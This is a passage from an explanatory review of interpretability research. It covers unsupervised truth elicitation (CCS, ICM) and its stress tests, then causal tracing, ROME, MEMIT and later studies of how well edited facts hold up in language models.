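Researchers can use the eigenvalues, without labels, as a warning that CCS may be unreliable. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, which suggests that those datasets contain several contrasts. But a single large eigenvalue does not identify the contrast, and Schouten and Bloem needed labels to recognise truth as the second direction in COPA.

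They also applied the method to statements about cities, each in an affirmative and a negated form. Llama-2-7b had separate directions for whether the whole statement is true, whether it would be true without the "not", and whether it contains a "not". The first property is the exclusive-or of the other two, so this is the arrangement Shah described, in a case where it is useful to the model. The separate directions may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations. In sentences without "not", the first two properties always agree, so a probe trained only on such sentences could learn either one.

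### Searching for labels instead of a direction

The newer method that outscored CCS in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* does not use activations at all. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole, and then trains the model on them. It gives each set a score:

score = α · P − I

P measures mutual predictability. The model predicts each example's label from all the other labelled examples, and P is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the assigned labels. I is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then labels one example at a time, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts some changes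 that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

On school mathematics and common misconceptions, training on ICM's labels came within 1.1 percentage points of training on correct labels. On Alpaca, it beat training on labels from human annotators by 2.5 points. A model trained on ICM's labels correctly judged an author's gender from blog posts 79.7% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. On average, a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with a variant of the method matched one trained with human labels, though it was worse at mathematics and coding.

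Logical consistency again matters less than mutual predictability, which the paper credits with most of the success. Removing logical consistency only moderately lowered accuracy on common misconceptions. On Alpaca it was essential, mainly because it stopped the search from giving every example the same label. An even simpler method may work as well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeatedly prompted a model with its own earlier labels and got similar accuracy with much less compute.

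Mutual predictability does not identify truth either, because any concept the model can apply coherently will score well. ICM also can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### Stress tests in 2026

The sun test shows what happens when the model has no reason to consider the right concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the more worrying case, in which another concept is more prominent. They compared CCS, PCA and several prompting methods, including the lower-compute alternative to ICM. They also tested probes trained with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, in the hope that they would generalise to harder tasks.

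In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem after reading that a professor supported one of them, picked at random. Accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, including those trained on the easy task. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when the punctuation changed, and within 2 points when the tense changed.

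Even when the prompt explicitly asked whether political statements were true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles, which combined the votes of many PCA directions.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of right and wrong answers in the training data. As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse with only correct maths solutions than with a balanced set, but they did about as well or better with only incorrect ones. The second result is hard to explain, because normalisation should remove the truth feature in both cases.

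In a second imbalanced task, closer to a real safety application, the methods had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download and run malware. Their training data was 99% or 100% safe. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5. No label-free method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

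Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the value judgements middling scores and the maths solutions extreme ones. They measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores. The ideal is close to 100%, and a method that treats both kinds of statement alike gets 50%. Every method without access to the right labels stayed below 60%. However, the mixture was artificial, and CCS failed partly because it sorted the statements by dataset.

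Combining CCS with labels from the easy task, or using ensembles, sometimes helped but was not reliable. Contrast pairs remain useful. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments, probes trained with labels still reached 94% and 85% on pairs containing distractions, so the right answers could still be recovered. These results overturn the idea that consistency can single out truth. They also limit the claim that CCS can find correct answers without labels to cases where truth is the most prominent contrast in the data. Checking whether it is requires labels, which don't exist for questions beyond human knowledge, so Canavan and colleagues warn that CCS could fail on those questions without anyone noticing.

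## Does knowing where a fact is processed tell us where to edit it?

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, changes a model's activations to find out which ones the model uses, whereas CCS only reads them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a language model stores facts. They then built an editing method, ROME, to change facts at the location they had found. The two methods seemed to fit together, which would mean that causal tracing could show engineers where to edit a model, an unusual result for interpretability research.

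### How causal tracing works

GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model no longer has good information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
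3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its saved clean copy.

The tracing effect of that activation is the probability it wins back:

effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Suppose the model's probability for the correct city is 0.92 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring a single activation brings it back to 0.60, that activation carries most of the information the model needs to name the city. Repeating this restoration for every layer and position maps where the information is.

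The same procedure can separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention by restoring only what one of them adds to the residual stream. A single layer adds too little to make a visible difference, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that restoring several layers together can exaggerate the peaks on such a map, and that noise unlike anything in the training data may give unreliable results.

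Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect peaked at the last token of the subject ("le", because the model splits "Needle" in two). At that position, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. A second peak, mostly due to attention, appeared in the upper layers at the end of the prompt. This is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

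In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Clean information about the subject apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it helps with the answer. They proposed that these layers retrieve facts about the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

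This has held up well as a description of the average fact. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They also found it in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. These models fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo checked the diffusion-model result by setting MLP outputs to zero and by a gradient-based calculation. Both methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

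### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME edits the last weight matrix, W, of one MLP layer. This matrix compresses the layer's expanded vector back to its normal length. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that takes a key k, a vector identifying the subject, and returns a value Wk, a vector containing the layer's information about that subject. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, we need a new matrix Ŵ that returns a different value v for the Space Needle's key while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

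The columns of K are the keys already in use, and the columns of V are their values. ROME computes the Ŵ that minimises the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v. Solving this takes four steps, where C = KKᵀ.

1. Assume that training made W the best fit for the existing pairs. A best fit satisfies WC = VKᵀ.
2. With the extra condition, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found.
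3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this becomes Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.
4. Multiplying by k and requiring Ŵk = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The numerator v − Wk is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer currently returns. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text, and it makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys share.

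As a two-dimensional example of the edit, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Λ = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly similar | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

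The edited key returns exactly the value we asked for and the orthogonal key's output is unchanged, but the similar key's output changes too. An edit can therefore cause side effects by partly changing the output for any subject whose key overlaps with the edited one.

In a real model, the researcher first has to find k and v. For k, Meng and colleagues run the subject's name through the model after various random openings and average the activations at the name's last token. For v, they use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". They use tracing to choose the layer and the token position.

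### Averages and individual facts

Meng and colleagues presented the edits as confirmation of the tracing results. They tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to where tracing had peaked. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

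But both peaks were averages, and these can match even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help us decide where to edit it. For example, tracing might peak at layer 6 for most facts and at layer 18 for the rest, while an edit at layer 6 works for all of them. Both averages would then be highest at layer 6.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J completed correctly. Editing methods usually change GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should do worse on those facts.

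For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues calculated the tracing effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise, restoring five layers at a time. They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

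At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
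|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once we know the layer, adding the tracing effect explains 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in edit scores. Much of the layer's R² of 0.947 may simply reflect failed edits at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. When nearly all edits succeed, there is also little variation left for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test in this respect, because they varied more within each layer. For those scores, the layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.303.

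### Looking for a task where tracing helps

Knowing where a fact is stored might matter more for deleting it than for replacing it with a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem, some of them closer to what tracing does. They used four editing methods: ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and ordinary training restricted to either one layer or five. In their example, the model correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain.

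| Editing problem | Goal | Most that tracing added to R² with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 0.032 |

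Tracing results predict editing success best for fact forcing, where they explain about 3% of the variation. Fact forcing is the variant most similar to tracing, since both try to recover the right answer after noise is added to the subject. Hase and colleagues compared the variants and attribute the stronger relationship to the noisy input. Even for fact forcing, a researcher would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

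The result was similar with a second dataset of questions, with GPT-2 XL, with a wider window of ten layers, with Meng and colleagues' original measures, and with tracing effects taken only from the last subject token. It also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also checked whether the result could be explained by most facts being spread so widely that any layer contains part of them. Only 74 of the 652 facts had effects concentrated in a few layers, and tracing was no more useful for those, raising R² from 0.927 to 0.929.

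The result of a trace also depends on how the prompt is worded, not just on the fact. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" gave layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" gave layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" gave layer 20. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool, and Benz and colleagues call for a deeper study. The layers fall in the same broad region, so the examples are compatible with the average picture, but a method whose result shifts by up to eight layers with the wording cannot identify a single layer for the fact.

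### The best layer depends more on the model than on the fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, but that causal tracing does not help with it. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) offer an explanation in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used a corrected version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared using the best layer for each fact with using one fixed layer for all facts. The fixed layer was nearly as good, usually with over 95% of edits succeeding. It differed between models but depended little on the dataset.

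The fixed layer was weakest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where it scored 0.83 on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.89 for choosing the best layer each time and 0.69 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. The gap between the fixed layer and tracing's layer was wider on Gemma 3 12B, where they scored 0.85 and 0.68. Tracing came closer on the facts that Meng and colleagues had used, where its layer scored 0.94 on GPT-2 XL and the fixed one scored 0.99. Datta and colleagues' method for predicting the best layer beat tracing by an average of only about 2% in overall score on GPT-2 XL, and tracing beat choosing a layer at random. Tracing seems to find roughly the right range of layers, which may be why papers such as *Moir* (2026) still use it to choose them.

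Even this weaker guidance varies between models. Park and Jo compared the average trace with the success of edits across layers and found a rank correlation of 0.98 for LLaDA but 0.33 for Dream, where edits worked well far beyond the traced region. They chose layers by trying out edits. In contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects gave better edits. It also compares averages, so it does not contradict the finding about individual facts.

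Together, these results overturn the claim that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit to change it. Average traces can still suggest a region worth trying in some models.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Later layers read the sum in the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. If layers 14 to 18 add information pointing to Seattle, an edit at layer 6 can outweigh it by adding a large enough vector pointing to Paris, though the original information about Seattle may still be there.

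Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL. They converted the residual stream at each layer into token scores. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the top answer only at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top answer at layer 24, so the model did not simply retrieve the new fact in the same way as the old one. Causal tracing had pointed to layer 7 rather than 17, and editing layer 7 gave similar results.

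Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If that is true, a successful edit at layer 18 is poor evidence that the fact was stored there before the edit, since the edit would have worked at layer 12 as well.

It is unclear how far this interchangeability goes. Both papers cite the same study of BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues. Meng's team cites it for the finding that layers can swap places with little effect, while Hase's team cites it for the finding that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if neighbouring layers are similar and distant ones are not, but ROME works across a wider range than neighbouring layers.

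Hase and colleagues think tracing may still correctly show where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights has the desired effect. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, which is also the best position for ROME on average. They note that they tested short English prompts on two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and that results might differ for other kinds of knowledge or other methods.

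### From a successful edit back to a location

Researchers often argue in the opposite direction. They change a component, see the expected change in behaviour, and conclude that the component is responsible for it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a case where this argument looked very strong, though it involved truthfulness and attention heads rather than facts and MLP layers.

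Wang and Veitch started from Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues had tested on Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, using questions that invite common misconceptions. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs. They scored the model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Steering the 16 chosen heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

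The selected heads beat a random baseline by a wide margin, but the comparison is not quite fair. The method calculates the steering direction from the same activations as the probe, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction. A random head might control truthfulness just as well with the right edit.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. For a layer whose heads have the combined output o, the edit adds this to the residual stream:

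(a·o)Wb

The matrix W maps head outputs into the stream, and b is the direction to add, with zeros for every head outside the chosen set. The product a·o sets the strength, which can vary by input. Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones.

With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training the attention output matrices of the whole model. But the random heads that had failed before were now often just as good. This undercuts the original reasoning, which would treat the chosen heads' success as excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in them. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result for the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

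This control shows that we cannot infer a location from a successful edit in this case, because the result looks the same whether or not the heads are special. It does not show that all locations are equivalent, since the other 19 single heads did not do as well. The chosen heads also kept a small advantage when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, so they may be related to what the model represents about truth. A trained edit may also create a new way of producing truthful answers instead of using an existing one, so its success should not be treated as evidence of how the unedited model works.

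In a version for ICLR Blogposts, Wang and Veitch discuss what "located here" could mean. The weakest sense is that an edit here can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. The strongest is that the location is unique or at least necessary, which would have to be true for someone to monitor truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. There may be useful senses in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that would apply to a location no better than a random one.

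### Are they really "knowledge" neurons?

Researchers can find the right location and still be wrong about what is in it. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that two to five MLP neurons hold a given fact. They found these "knowledge neurons" by measuring how strongly the probability of the correct answer depends on each neuron's activation. Switching the neurons off changed that probability.

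In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. BERT had to choose the right word in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". It identified the plural neuron for every noun tested with a plural word. By the measures Dai and colleagues used for facts, grammatical number was as localised as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

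So the search is not specific to knowledge. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with singular nouns but more often goes with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of which words tend to appear together. The neurons also did not decide the answer, since switching them off changed probabilities but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word.

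Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on grammatical sentences and could no longer distinguish an early MLP site from a late attention site. They report the same for many individual facts. This is another sign that the average pattern for facts describes some of them badly, though it does not refute that pattern, which Park and Jo found again in four models.

They reject Hase and colleagues' broader suggestion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. They think the problem is that researchers looked only at MLP layers, and that an account that also included attention would be more useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly proposes editing the components that look up a fact, because such edits may be harder to get around than edits guided by effects on the output.

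Testing such proposals is difficult because nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a fact. Checking one localisation method against another shows only whether they agree. With *LACUNA* (2026), a set of tests for methods that remove knowledge from models, researchers avoid this problem by choosing which weights will hold certain information before the model learns it. They can then compare the location a method identifies with the true one, at least for knowledge they placed themselves.

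## Do edited facts hold up under stricter tests?

Hase and colleagues doubted that tracing shows where to edit, but they did not doubt that ROME changes a model's answer. Their rewrite score only measures how the model completes one prompt, though. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and still place the tower in Paris when asked about the fact in a different way. Later studies tested whether this happens.

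### The three original measures

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they compiled for the purpose. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the three main checks are:

- **Edited prompt:** after "The Eiffel Tower is in", Rome should be more probable than Paris.
- **Paraphrases:** the same should hold after rewordings such as "The location of the Eiffel Tower is".
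- **Neighbouring facts:** after "The Louvre is in", Paris should still be more probable than Rome.

ROME did very well when each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), did nearly as well with 10,000 edits at once. The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed on GPT-J.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
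|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit per copy | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| ROME, 10,000 edits in succession | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |

Ordinary training did not match this result. When Meng and colleagues trained GPT-J on each new fact, it passed every edited prompt but only 10.3% of the neighbour prompts, because it also gave the new answer for other subjects.

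The measures still leave a lot out. The edited-prompt check compares only two answers, so an edit passes if Rome has a probability of 2% and Paris 1%, even if the model would say "London". This was rarely a problem for ROME on the edited prompt, where the new answer led by 98 percentage points on average in GPT-2 XL, compared with 63 points on paraphrases. The paraphrases all name the subject and ask for the same property. The neighbour prompts never mention the Eiffel Tower, so they cannot reveal damage to other facts about it. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses a harder version of the neighbour prompts that puts the edited sentence first: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". None of the three checks requires the model to write an answer. Researchers still use them, for example in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge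 Editing Collapse* (2026).

### Do the consequences follow?

Changing one fact in a language model should change others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then infer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling. It should also be able to name the profession of Prince's sibling and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should apply the edit when Prince is called "Prince Roger Nelson", still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling, and give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

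Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older editor, MEND, on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using roughly 700 to 1,000 edits from each of three sets of facts. They counted only edits that had worked on the edited fact, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. Average accuracy was still between 38% and 66%. Models answered at least 87% of questions correctly when the question used an alias for the subject. They did worse on logical consequences of the edit, especially for well-known subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 54% on these questions for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

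Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore infer many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so weak reasoning cannot explain all of ROME's failures. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. In the rest, it avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

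Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, used multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They tested 3,000 questions with up to four edited facts each, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of three wordings correctly. The results for GPT-J were:

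| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model could recall every fact involved but answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, so the test partly measures reasoning, but this does not explain the fall to 7% after editing. Step-by-step reasoning improved ROME's results, probably because the model then writes down the intermediate name and can respond to it as it would to an edited prompt.

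These results contradict the claim that an edit changes what a model knows, at least if knowing a fact includes being able to use it.

### Does an edit attach to the words or to the subject?

Meng and colleagues had themselves pointed out that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

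In informal experiments described on the forum LessWrong, mostly with GPT-2, edits seemed to depend on the prompt naming the edited subject. After an edit relocating the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower there whenever the prompt named it. But when a prompt about Rome didn't mention the tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. An edit to the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue had no effect when the prompt described her by a film she had appeared in.

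However, an edit can also affect subjects worded differently from the edited one. In the same experiments, changing what cheese is made from did not affect "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar, feta or gouda. This fits the mathematics of ROME, in which an edit also affects subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key. The high alias scores may have a similar cause, since an alias like "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the edited name.

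An edit can also change a model's answers about other properties of the same subject. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. The model should still answer that the Games take place every four years, but edited models often give the new answer to questions about other properties. On such questions, GPT-J's answers stayed the same 37% of the time after ROME edits and 53% after MEMIT edits. The paper's own editor, FiNE, which changes individual neurons selected for each fact, raised this to 84%. It improved accuracy on the logical consequences of edits only slightly, from 14.8% before any editing to 17.5%.

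### What happens after many edits?

ROME performed well for about 10 successive edits to the same model and got worse from 32 onward. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on all three measures. A model so damaged that it ranked Rome and Paris at random would also score 50%, so this result doesn't show that half the edits worked.

To spread an edit over several MLP layers, MEMIT first finds the activation that would produce the new answer at the highest of them. It then works upwards from the lowest, and each layer supplies a share of the required change. With five layers, the lowest supplies a fifth, the next a quarter of what remains, and so on, so that all five contribute equally. Within each layer, MEMIT adds this matrix to the weights:

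Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, R holds the differences between the target and current values, and C summarises the existing keys, as in ROME. ROME fits one new fact exactly, while MEMIT allows small errors on both new and old facts to keep the total error low.

MEMIT works best when all the edits are made at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that catastrophic forgetting began after about 1,400 edits. With ROME, a single edit could make the model repeat one word endlessly.

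Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these sudden collapses to a mismatch between ROME's published equation and its code. The equation uses only the averaged key, k. The code used k in some places and the key from the plain prompt, k₀, in others:

Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

The denominator is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but it can be close to zero when two different keys are used, which makes the change to the weights very large. In a two-dimensional example where C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01 instead of 1, and the change is about 100 times larger.

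Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, r-ROME passed 97.9% of edited prompts, compared with 62.4% for the original code, but it passed only 59.5% of neighbour prompts. The error barely affected ROME's original results. On 5,000 separate edits, the combined score was 89.3 with the old code and 92.2 with the new. Even with the correction, the model gradually deteriorated, and the most troublesome facts stayed hard to edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that a similar correction kept the model stable but often failed to insert those facts. Adding a random opening to the test prompt raised success on the edited prompt to 100%, but only 17% of paraphrases worked on GPT-2 XL and 33% on GPT-J.

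### What if the model has to write the answer?

Many later papers scored edits with teacher forcing, which means they fed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and counted how many tokens it predicted correctly. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token. The edited model begins with "Albert". Without teacher forcing, it would continue with "Einstein" and get nothing right. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm", and the model then predicts "Conrad" and "Röntgen". It scores two out of three, even though it would not have produced this answer on its own. The evaluation also stops after the third token, so it misses anything wrong that the model would have added.

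Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with ordinary question answering, in which the model generates the whole answer, including where it ends. They tested six editors on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, using ordinary questions that the models had got wrong. In their first test, on Llama-2-7b-chat, average success was 38.5%, compared with the usual figure of roughly 96% under the older procedure. r-ROME, the corrected form of ROME, scored 58.5%. WISE and GRACE, newer editors that keep edits in added memory, scored 21.6% and 1.2%.

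Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the evaluation at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. For ROME, the stopping rule mattered far more than teacher forcing:

| Change to the evaluation | Question alone | Question with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model continues from its own tokens | 98.5% → 96.7% | 93.0% → 85.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 95.4% → 47.8% | 78.3% → 55.6% |

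WISE's scores dropped more without teacher forcing, by 14 and 25 points. When edited models had to stop by themselves, they often repeated the answer or added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The AI judge marked repeated correct answers as wrong, so some of these failures were in the form of the answer rather than the fact.

On CounterFact, the dataset built for ROME, the corrected version still answered 84% to 88% of edited prompts correctly under the realistic procedure. This confirms the narrower claim that a small change to the weights reliably changes the targeted completion. The corrected version answered only 42% to 49% of paraphrased prompts correctly.

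Accuracy was far lower after successive edits. Each of the three models answered 0.1% of the ordinary questions correctly after 1,000 ROME edits made one at a time. Stricter scoring explains only part of the gap from the 97.9% that Gupta and colleagues reported, because ROME scored between 3% and 11% even under teacher forcing. The models and facts also differed.

### Do newer editors solve the problem?

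AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, aims to stop edits from interfering with existing knowledge. It multiplies each change Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are keys for facts to preserve. The new weights then return the same values for those keys:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

This only works if the preserved keys leave some directions free. In two dimensions, preserving the output for (0, 1) still allows the output for (1, 0) to change, but preserving the output for (0.6, 0.8) as well fixes both. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component as free, and they estimate those keys from a sample of 100,000 facts.

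After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit passed 98.9% of edited prompts, 94.2% of paraphrases and 67.9% of neighbour prompts. MEMIT passed 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. AlphaEdit therefore avoids much of the damage from successive edits, although its neighbour score is still below the 89.5% measured before editing.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these scores, but the edited models wrote incoherent text, partly because of a bug in the text-generation code. Fixing the bug helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or the edits.

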